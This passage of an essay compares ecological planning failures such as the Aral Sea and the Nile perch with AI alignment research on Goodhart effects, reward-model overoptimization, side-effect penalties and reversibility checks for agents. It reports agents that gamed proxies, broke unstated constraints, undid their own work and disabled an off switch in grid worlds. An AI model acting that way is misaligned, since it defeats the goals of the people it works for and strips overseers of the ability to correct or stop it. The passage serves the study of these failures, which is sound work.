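A selected sample can still support some conclusions. One clear exception, such as the shrinking of the Aral Sea, is enough to show that better forecasts don't always prevent disasters. The shrimp are an equally clear exception to the claim that planners always sacrifice something they don't value, because the managers lost the fish they wanted.

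### Warnings after the event

People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was foreseeable. Dörner and Güss point out that bad outcomes can also follow from sound decisions. In their example, someone takes up jogging to protect their heart, steps in a hole and needs foot surgery.

The best protection against hindsight bias is to rely on what people wrote at the time. The dates of the shrimp research make Montana's stocking look more reasonable, while a 1968 prediction in *Pravda* that the Aral Sea would disappear strengthens the case against the Soviet planners.

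Later accounts can make a warning look much clearer than it was. They do this with the ornithologist Zheng Zuoxin, who also argued publicly for killing sparrows. Other warnings were clear but partly wrong. Froggatt feared harm to ground-nesting birds, and Fryer feared harm to the fishery. A decision-maker who took these warnings literally would have prepared for the wrong harm.

They were still reasons to investigate. A warning doesn't have to be accurate to justify a cheap test of whether it is.

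### Whose objective was it?

Several of these governments lacked the single set of beliefs and single set of weights that the word "optimizer" suggests. For example, a study of the seabed could have been valuable to the Soviet state but worthless to its irrigation ministry, so the better-knowledge test gives a different result for each.

The tests therefore work best when applied to whoever could make the decision in practice, which was not always the body with legal authority. On Lake Victoria, Ugandan fisheries officials probably ordered the secret release without any legal right. Averaging their objectives with those of the Jinja laboratory would wrongly suggest that the government was moderately cautious.

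Who decides also depends on whether others can reverse the action. Suppose five agencies could each release a fish, and each independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the release is irreversible, the outcome reflects the objective of the most enthusiastic agency. Diverting water is different because somebody has to keep paying for canals and opening the gates. The water ministry needed and got the Soviet leadership's support for more than twenty years, which makes it harder to blame the loss of the Aral Sea on one faction.

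## Goodhart effects: when optimizing a partial measure destroys what it leaves out

The thistle weevil, the Nile perch and Soviet irrigation all delivered at least part of what their planners wanted, while something with little or no weight in the objective collapsed. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a 2014 comment on Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described this as a general hazard of optimization. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

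This is one form of *Goodhart effect*, which occurs when optimizing a measure makes it stop tracking what it stood for. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control.

Russell reasons that if reducing a neglected variable helps the objective even slightly, the optimizer gains by reducing it, and nothing in the objective limits the reduction. He wrote only that this happens "often", and a post on the AI Alignment Forum, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that the claim is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold when maximizing something pushes variables to values that would not otherwise occur, but perhaps not when the objective only requires them to take some plausible value.

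### When the damage is certain

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which the damage is certain. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their true utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises. A state *s* lists the value of each attribute. The world can't supply unlimited amounts of everything, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also increases with each attribute. *U* and *C* are continuous, and each attribute *sᵢ* has a floor *bᵢ* below which it can't fall.

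A robot changes the world on the person's behalf, but its objective, called a *proxy*, includes only some of the attributes. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the others. The robot moves gradually from one possible state to another, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, which would lower *C* and allow slightly more of an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

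Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad. Their main theorem covers when it is. It requires that, for every utility level *u*, however low, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and utility of at least *u* is compact, ignoring the floors. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then for any proxy that omits something, a low enough floor on any one omitted attribute guarantees that optimizing the proxy will eventually bring true utility down to *u* or below. If the set is not compact for some *u*, the guarantee fails.

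The proof extends the same argument. Because the set of states with a utility of at least *u* is compact, one of its states has the set's highest proxy score. From that state, if the floor allows, the robot can give up a little more of an omitted attribute to gain a little of one in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so its utility must be below *u*. A robot that maximizes the proxy therefore can't stay at *u* or above.

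Compactness sounds exotic, but diminishing returns are usually enough to produce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained per unit of shared capacity used. The set is compact if *U* and *C* are sums of a separate term for each attribute, if each sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and if every attribute always uses at least some minimum capacity per unit.

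Their own example is a system that recommends content online. Advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community compete for users' limited attention. When the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens when it optimizes any other pair.

### A river shared by cotton and a lake

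In another invented example, a river carries 100 units of water, which planners can divide between cotton (*c*) and a lake (*s*). The true value is √*c* + √*s*, so each extra unit given to either use adds less value than the one before. The planners' proxy for this value is *c* alone.

| Water for cotton (the proxy) | Water for the lake | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
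| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

As the proxy climbs from 0 to 100, the true value rises to about 14.1, when the water is split evenly between the cotton and the lake, and then falls back to 10. The last five units of water add only 0.25 to the value of the cotton and reduce the lake's value by 2.24. Early results would be misleading, because more cotton does raise the true value until the proxy reaches 50.

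The lake can't get any lower than empty, so the planners in this example never end up worse off than they started. They could if farmers also pumped groundwater that people drink. Suppose each unit pumped takes 1 off the true value. If farmers pump 60 units, cotton gets 160 and the true value falls to about −47. If they pump 300, the true value falls to −280.

Whether draining the lake is a disaster also depends on how much the lake matters. If its water is worth only a tenth as much, so that the true value is √*c* + 0.1√*s*, the best division scores 10.05 and giving everything to cotton scores 10. The lake still disappears, but almost no value is lost. The later dispute over Lake Victoria's cichlids was largely about how much weight to give the fish.

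### Which of the six cases fit

The Aral Sea is the best example of a Goodhart effect, because water that evaporates from an irrigated field can't reach the lake. By 2025 the lake had lost more than 90% of its area.

Even so, the planners were worse optimizers than the robot in the theorem. Their canals leaked so much water that, by reducing the leaks, they could have both grown more cotton and kept more water in the lake.

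The Nile perch case partly fits the theorem. A lake produces a limited amount of food, and perch reduce the number of cichlids by eating them. The theorem's conclusion doesn't depend on the optimizer's method, so it also applies to the trawling for cichlids that governments had planned before the perch took over.

But the officials could decide only whether to release the perch, not how many cichlids it would eat. Perhaps half the species survived. A large catch may also not have required so many extinctions. Cichlids and perch compete for the same food, but a lake might produce nearly as much fish while keeping more of its species.

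The sparrow campaign and the shrimp introduction do not fit the theorem. The theorem's robot succeeds in raising its proxy, whereas China's harvest fell and Flathead Lake's kokanee vanished. The theorem also assumes a shared constraint, so that having less of one thing always makes room for more of another. But sparrows protected the grain by eating insects, so killing them left less grain. Both failures came from a false belief about causes, so they are poor evidence for Russell's warning.

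Cane toads and thistle weevils destroyed things their planners had left out of the objective, but this destruction did nothing to advance it. Killing snakes did not increase sugar production, and ranchers gained nothing when weevils ate Platte thistle where no musk thistle grew. The objective gave planners no reason to prefer a harmful animal to a harmless one that worked equally well, but little reason to avoid it. Damage from this kind of indifference is less certain than damage from competition, because it depends on which options happen to be available.

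### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. Each has a rough counterpart in the cases:

| Kind | How the measure fails | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | Agencies copied Kootenay Lake, a striking success that owed much to unusual currents |
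| Extremal | Optimization goes beyond the range in which the measure worked | Irrigation did the Aral little harm until it had used up the water that the deltas used to lose |
| Causal | Acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal | People killed sparrows to save grain |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the measure | Local officials had political reasons to exaggerate their sparrow kills |

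The sparrow campaign used the number of dead birds as a proxy for grain saved. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this causal Goodhart effect with a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Killing sparrows was worse than useless because it raised the count while reducing the harvest.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify the "cobra effect" as adversarial. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The Soviet irrigation ministry had a similar incentive, since its budget grew with the amount of construction rather than with the harvest. The Aral Sea therefore belongs in two rows of the table. Manheim and Garrabrant say that different kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together.

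Their definition requires a goal that the optimizer intends. The officials who wanted Nile perch in Lake Victoria intended a bigger catch and got one, so the catch was an accurate measure of their goal. The case is a Goodhart effect only for people who took the catch as a sign that the lake was serving everyone well. This limits the comparison with AI. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's designer cares about the attributes they failed to include and would regret the result, whereas some of the historical planners did not.

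### When does stronger optimization do harm?

Machine learning researchers can measure Goodhart effects directly. They often train a language model to score well with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model to represent people's true preferences. As training continued, the gold model's score for the answers first rose and then fell, much like the value of the water in the river example.

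*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes alternatives to that curve, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. For instance, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor the behavior that optimization selects.

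Some theorists model the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is the error. The result of optimizing *M* depends largely on the "tails" of *G* and ξ, meaning how common extreme values are. Height has a light tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a heavy tail, because a few people are thousands of times richer than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) showed that if the error has a heavier tail than the goal, the highest scores can come mostly from huge errors, and among the top candidates, higher proxy scores can then go with lower values of the true goal.

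In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the 2024 analysis's assumption that the error was unrelated to the goal. When the goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the goal. If the goal's variance is twice the error's and the two are unrelated, about two-thirds of each increase in the proxy is real improvement. They also constructed a case where the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Strong enough optimization then drives the goal to its minimum.

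In that second case, making the error's tail somewhat lighter made the goal fall faster, so the tail's thickness alone is not a sufficient guide to the harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a simpler progression, in which optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier than the goal's. The error is especially bad when the proxy and what it omits compete for a fixed resource, because improving the proxy then makes what it omits worse.

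Optimizing a bad proxy sometimes only wastes effort. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. In the second half of training it averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03 and showed no sustained rise or fall.

*AM-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the problem of omitted values by testing AI agents on tasks with some of the information removed. When details of the goal or the context were missing, the agents still respected the task's constraints in over 90% of runs. When a constraint was missing, that fell to 4.7%, and in 77.5% of runs the agents finished the task while breaking a constraint. When a constraint was worded vaguely, they respected the constraints in 46.6% of runs. These results show how easily an agent can complete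 a task at the expense of something its instructions omit, but not whether it was indifferent to the constraint or had no way to guess it.

### A better proxy, or less optimization

One reply to Russell is that real optimizers don't have to push a bad proxy to its limit. In the river example, any division that gives some water to each use scores above 10, so planners who had capped cotton at 80 or even 95 units would have been better off than at the start, without knowing the ideal split. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the related point that extremal Goodhart effects, which appear when an optimizer searches too hard and leaves the familiar range, don't arise with typical outcomes.

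Another reply is that the proxy only needs to be good enough. Suppose the planners include the lake but value it at half its true worth, so that they maximize √*c* + 0.5√*s*. They will give it 20 units, for a true value of 13.4, which is over four-fifths of the possible gain. But a proxy that includes everything can still fail. Planners who maximize *c* + 0.9*s* value water in the lake almost as highly as water on the cotton, yet they give the lake nothing because each unit always scores higher on the cotton. The Soviet comparison of water values had the same flaw.

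For AI, the two replies are connected, because a better proxy can withstand more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much true reward a developer can gain:

gain ∝ √min{log M, K}

*M* is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the reward model, and *K* measures how far training moves the language model from its original behavior. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization brings no benefit and may do harm. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a large model instead of people, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results.

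The formula suggests that limited optimization can help, but that the gain from better proxies is hard to increase. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are even more pessimistic about proxies. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. They assume that pursuing an arbitrary objective to the limit would leave the world far worse than it is now. That seems plausible for an agent able to rearrange the whole world, but much less plausible for an agent with limited abilities, such as one that can only book gym classes. They also show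 that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

People can also change the proxy as they go, an approach Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider alongside limits on the robot's impact. In their model, a person checks on the robot at intervals and gives it a new objective made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. In the river example, this means pursuing cotton until the split is even and then stopping. Updating the objective this way is guaranteed to improve outcomes if the robot wastes nothing and does not change the world too fast for people to respond. If the robot might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from how people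 behave, instead of pursuing a fixed objective.

The Aral Sea shrank slowly enough that Soviet officials could have made this kind of correction, but they did not. At Lake Victoria, a new objective would have come too late, because nobody could remove the perch by the time the harm was visible.

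## Impact measures: would a penalty on side effects have prevented these failures?

Because a new objective can come too late, some AI researchers have looked for a way to limit damage in advance without listing everything an objective leaves out. Their idea is to extend an agent's objective with an *impact measure*, a penalty on how much the agent changes the world.

Amodei and colleagues explain why one general penalty on side effects might work. A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but can't think of everything else it might break. However, many side effects are bad whatever the task. For example, neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to do harm on average, because the world already suits people fairly well and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

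Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the idea as

U = u − μR

where *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures how much the agent changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. They would cap *u* but not *R*, so that no amount of success could make up for an enormous impact.

A penalty on side effects gives some weight to every outcome in the agent's model but adds nothing to the model. It would therefore probably help with losses that planners foresaw and ignored, but much less with losses they never foresaw.

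To measure *R*, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values twice, once assuming it is running and once assuming it was never switched on, and *R* is the largest difference between the two estimates. The facts can be unimportant in themselves, because they hope that an AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

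Armstrong and Levinstein don't want every accident to count toward the penalty. If an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then swings a close election, it has changed history, but not in a way that anyone could have predicted. Only predictable differences add to *R*, and they point out that the penalty shrinks when the AI has trouble predicting a fact. They consider this useful for separating small accidental effects from large deliberate ones, but it also means that an agent with no idea that it is about to cause a famine isn't penalized for it.

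### Two ways to measure change

Breaking a vase and moving it are both changes, but only one of them is permanent. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base their penalty on this difference. They first define how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, *x*, to another, *y*:

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the average over chance events, and max means the agent follows its best plan. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slow journeys count for less. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *y* and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and reachability is the chance of ever reaching *y*.

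*Relative reachability* is then the average loss of reachability over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

Here *c* is the current state, *b* is a baseline state for comparison, and |S| is the number of possible states *s*. The agent earns its task reward minus β × *d*, where β is the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want β to be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

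A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Under that rule, the first broken vase incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking another 99 adds nothing. The relative reachability penalty keeps rising as more states become unreachable.

The second measure, *attainable utility preservation*, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals, which the designers may pick at random:

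penalty = λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the second sum keeps the result from depending on the units of the goals. Spilling paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so it should often change Qᵢ even when the goals are chosen at random.

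The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Suppose that draining a lake reduces the most fish the planners could catch from 10 to 0 and increases the most cotton they could grow from 10 to 20. The changes add up to 20 and the scale is also 20, so the penalty is λ, half of which comes from the extra cotton.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because an agent about to be switched off can achieve much more if it disables the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this. Krakovna and colleagues accept the point but warn that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making the world better.

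### A lake with five levels

A hypothetical lake has five possible levels, from 4 (full) to 0 (empty). Planners can lower it to irrigate fields, but nothing can raise it again. Because they irrigate the best land first, the first level of water they take adds 40 to the value of the crops, and the next three add 30, 20 and 10. Their objective gives the lake no weight, so without a penalty they empty it.

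Adding a relative reachability penalty with γ = 1 compares each choice with leaving the lake alone. All five levels are reachable from a full lake, but only levels 2, 1 and 0 are reachable from level 2. Each level of water the planners take makes one of the five states unreachable, which adds β/5 to their penalty. They should leave the last level alone when β/5 exceeds 10, or when β is above 50.

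| Strength of the penalty (β) | Level the planners choose | Value of crops |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0 (empty) | 100 |
| 50 to 100 | 1 | 90 |
| 100 to 150 | 2 | 70 |
| 150 to 200 | 3 | 40 |
| Above 200 | 4 (full) | 0 |

At β = 60, for example, emptying the lake scores 100 − 60 × 4/5 = 52, and stopping at level 1 scores 90 − 60 × 3/5 = 54, so the planners now keep some of the water even though nobody has told them the lake matters.

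But somebody still has to choose β, which amounts to choosing how much of the lake to keep. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then weakening it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the planners would first act when β fell just below 200, and they would take one level.

The result also depends on the lake being impossible to refill. If the lake would refill once the planners closed the canals, the penalty at γ = 1 would be zero, and they would empty it whatever the value of β. A lower γ would penalize the delay. With γ = 0.99 per year, a full lake 50 years away would count as about 60% reachable. This matters for the Aral Sea, whose water could in principle have returned slowly, unlike an extinct species.

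### Compared with what?

Both measures need a baseline, and a poor choice can make an agent behave strangely. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

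Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the incentive to interfere with the customer, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a change. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

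A third option, *stepwise inaction*, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by undoing it. To include delayed effects, the agent has to predict what would follow from acting and from doing nothing. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behavior in all three main tests.

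The choice of baseline would have mattered at Lake Victoria, where cichlids were declining before the perch arrived. Measuring side effects from the starting state would have penalized the fisheries officials for the effects of dirty water and other people's fishing. With inaction as the baseline, the penalty would have covered only what the perch added, which might have been modest if governments without the perch had gone on to trawl for cichlids as they planned.

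Stepwise inaction doesn't penalize an agent for damage that would also occur if it did nothing from then on, which would have mattered at the Aral Sea. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means leaving the canal gates open, the lake shrinks in the baseline too. Soviet planners would have incurred a penalty when they opened each canal, but none for keeping it open for the next thirty years.

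This baseline also doesn't reward repairs. China reportedly imported sparrows after the campaign, but the imports would have counted as a new change compared with doing nothing at that point. Relative reachability would at best have given them no penalty, and attainable utility might have penalized them.

### Tests in simulated worlds

The 2019 experiments used five tiny grid worlds in which an agent could cause a side effect on its way to a goal, such as wedging a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of them. An agent that planned ahead with attainable utility preservation avoided it in all five, although its other goals were random. Five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world.

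An agent whose penalty compared only the next step disabled its off switch, because the benefit of doing so came later. Looking only one step ahead is a serious limitation for ecosystems, where harm can take years or decades to appear, as it did with the shrimp and the Nile perch.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent earns reward by, for example, building gray patterns, and its side effects are measured by how much it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. Agents trained in the ordinary way did the task well but destroyed many green patterns.

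Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation with a single other goal, which a program generated from random exploration of the game. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the side effects. On another task it reduced side effects by only a quarter, and on a third task it earned less reward. Penalizing every change from the starting state protected the green cells better when nothing else was moving, but an agent trained that way usually earned no reward when new cells kept appearing.

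The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered here too. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The team also warned that the measure might not register effects far from the agent. Much of the damage from the Aral's dust was of this kind.

### Attempts with language-model agents

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in anything larger than a small grid. Agents built on language models work with email, files and company databases, and their developers have mostly used simpler methods. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the simplest, a written instruction. When a user leaves out details, the agent should fill them in while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

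In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) kept the form of Turner's penalty but replaced the other goals with scores from weaker AI models and strengthened the penalty after each bad outcome. They note that this method suits frequent harms better than rare catastrophes.

Other researchers have focused on whether an action can be undone. In *POLAR* (2026), Kang, Cho and colleagues describe a program that checks each change an agent proposes to a database. Using rules people wrote in advance, it looks for a series of steps that would reverse the change, scores the series from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. They tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the weaker models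 gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but the stronger ones often got worse, and one fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop's tasks. The study shows that such a rule can reduce performance, but its scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented.

Asking a person for approval is less drastic than blocking an action. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and require approval for the three hardest to reverse. They tested this rule on records of 2,158 past runs. In 29 of these, an attacker had manipulated the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The rule would have asked for approval of that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that asked before any change to data would have done so in 18. The difference came entirely from treating visits to web pages as a possible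 way of leaking data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run.

Their classifier puts any action it doesn't recognize into the most serious class. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty instead shrinks when the agent can't predict what will happen. This is probably the most important difference between the two approaches for ecological decisions, because planners often didn't know the consequences.

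Waghmare and Sufi also found that undoing a change can itself cause damage. When they restored a saved copy of a file, they recovered the original text but erased what a colleague had added since.

### What the penalty would have counted

Suppose the planners in the six cases had calculated the penalty honestly from their own beliefs at the time:

| | Changes the penalty would have counted | Main harm it would have missed |
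|---|---|---|
| Opossum shrimp | Shrimp in the lakes for good | Loss of the kokanee |
| Sparrows | Far fewer sparrows | Lost grain and famine |
| Cane toads | Toads in Queensland for good | Deaths of native predators |
| Thistle weevil | Less musk thistle, slight damage to native thistles | Steep decline of Platte thistle |
| Nile perch | Perch in the lake for good, fewer cichlids | Loss of whole species |
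| Aral Sea | Most of the lake gone | Salt storms and a harsher climate |

The Aral Sea is the best case for an impact measure. Planners predicted that the lake would shrink, and any reasonable measure would have counted that as an impact. Only a strong penalty would have stopped irrigation on a typical field, where water was worth more than 20 times as much as in the lake. A weaker penalty could still have saved part of the lake by ruling out irrigation on the poorest fields, as in the example with five levels.

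At Lake Victoria, the size of the penalty would have depended on how officials described the fish. Amodei and colleagues warn that the description can determine whether a spinning fan counts as constantly changing or not changing at all. A model with 500 entries for the fish, instead of one for "trash fish," could show hundreds of losses rather than a single decline, but only to someone who expected extinctions. The officials probably didn't expect them, so the decline would have looked reversible.

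A penalty on gains might have prevented the shrimp disaster, but for the wrong reason. Attainable utility preservation would have penalized the introduction because the managers expected it to produce many more kokanee. It would have applied the same penalty to an introduction that worked.

A penalty based on average outcomes can also give an agent a reason not to find out what its actions will do. Suppose China's planners had thought that killing sparrows was equally likely to raise or lower the harvest by 27 million tons. Qᵢ is an average, so their expected ability to produce grain would not have changed, and that goal would have added nothing to the penalty. If they had studied the question beforehand and learned which was true, the same campaign would have counted as a change of 27 million tons. Designers could avoid this by calculating the size of the change in each possible case and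 then averaging, which gives 27 million tons with or without the study.

### A ban on releasing anything that breeds

One reply is that planners don't need to predict the harm if they can recognize an irreversible act. A rule against releasing any new species that can breed in the wild requires no knowledge of food webs. It would have stopped the releases of the shrimp, toads, weevil and perch, which caused four of the six disasters.

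Relative reachability leads to nearly the same rule. Suppose a model describes a lake by a list of yes-or-no facts, including whether it contains shrimp, and planners can still change all the others. Once the shrimp can't be removed, the half of all states without shrimp are unreachable, so *d* is 1/2, even if the model contains nothing about what shrimp eat.

A penalty on side effects would give a useful introduced insect the same score as a harmful one. In the 1880s the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, was killing citrus trees across southern California. The entomologist Albert Koebele went to Australia to look for its natural enemies, and in late 1888 and early 1889 he sent back 129 vedalia beetles, a kind of ladybug. His colleague Daniel Coquillett put them on an infested orange tree under a tent, saw that they ate the scale, then released them. By 1890 the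 scale was no longer a serious pest. When growers sprayed DDT in the 1940s and killed the beetles, the scale came back, which is good evidence that the beetles had been controlling it.

The ban would have kept out the vedalia along with the cane toad, and the vedalia was not a rare success. Suckling and Sforza's figures for weed control imply that a ban would have prevented four serious harms but also roughly 160 successes (32% of 512 agents). Even if 16 agents were actually harmful, the ban would have prevented about ten successes for each harm.

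A slightly less crude rule, a ban on animals with broad diets, does much better. It would have stopped the toad, the shrimp and the perch, which all eat many kinds of prey, and allowed the vedalia, which eats little besides the cottony cushion scale and its close relatives. Adding the rule against insects that accept native relatives of the target weed would have stopped the thistle weevil. I chose these rules knowing how the cases turned out, so their success in every case proves little, but it does suggest that knowing a little about diet helps a great deal.

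Neither rule would have helped with the sparrows or the Aral Sea, because nobody released anything in either case. A wider ban on irreversible harm might cover both, but planners would again need to foresee the harm. The deaths in China's famine were irreversible, and the planners did not know that killing sparrows would contribute to them.

Planners could also seek approval for irreversible acts, as Waghmare and Sufi's agents do. Similar checks existed for the Nile perch, where officials apparently evaded them, and for the cane toad, where the prime minister overruled them. Designers can build a penalty or an approval step into an AI agent, but planners who care only about fish or sugar have little reason to accept either.

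### Keeping options open for a later goal

Turner and colleagues see the design of an AI as a repeated exchange in which people give the agent a goal, watch what it does and then correct the goal. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the new goal requires. The designers don't know what the right goal will be, but an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will probably still be able to pursue that one. This is their main argument for preserving options, and it doesn't depend on predicting harm.

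This fits the thistle weevil and the Nile perch well. People cared much more about native thistles and cichlids a few decades after the releases than before them. A planner who expected values to change might have protected both without knowing which species people would come to care about.

The argument is weaker when inaction also destroys options. Under both inaction baselines, an agent that never acts receives no penalty. California's citrus growers were losing their orchards to scale insects, and an agent that refused to release the vedalia beetle would have received no penalty while the trees died. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls the approach promising for the medium term but says even defining low impact remains difficult.

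## Would a highly capable AI be too competent to cause a catastrophe by accident?

An impact measure is something designers have to add to an agent's objective. Some critics think a sufficiently capable AI would not need one, because any AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe could also avoid causing one by accident. They doubt that a *careless agent*, meaning a capable agent that causes harm as a by-product of its task without seeking harm or power, could cause a catastrophe.

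Their argument has two premises:

1. An agent able to cause a catastrophe would foresee it.
2. An agent that foresaw a catastrophe would avoid it.

The word "accident" makes the second premise easy to miss. If an accident is harm the agent did not foresee, the first premise is enough to rule it out. But people who worry about careless agents also mean harm that an agent predicts and ignores, as Soviet planners did with the shrinking of the Aral Sea, and both premises must be true to rule that out.

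As with the cane toads, the agent weighs its gain *B* against the harm *H*, its probability *p* and its weight *w*, and goes ahead when

*B* > *wpH*

The first premise is that *p* will be close to 1 whenever a catastrophe is coming. The second is that *w* will be large enough to stop the agent. Greater capability should make *p* more accurate, so the main disagreement is over whether it also affects *w*.

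### Pinker's argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. One of his examples is an AI whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. It floods a town because the goal does not mention the people who live there.

Pinker calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire human brains but makes elementary blunders about what people meant. Pinker argues that the ability to choose well between conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra feature that engineers might forget to install. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* carries a shorter version of the argument,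 in which he calls a system that pursues one goal, oblivious to all others, "artificially stupid".

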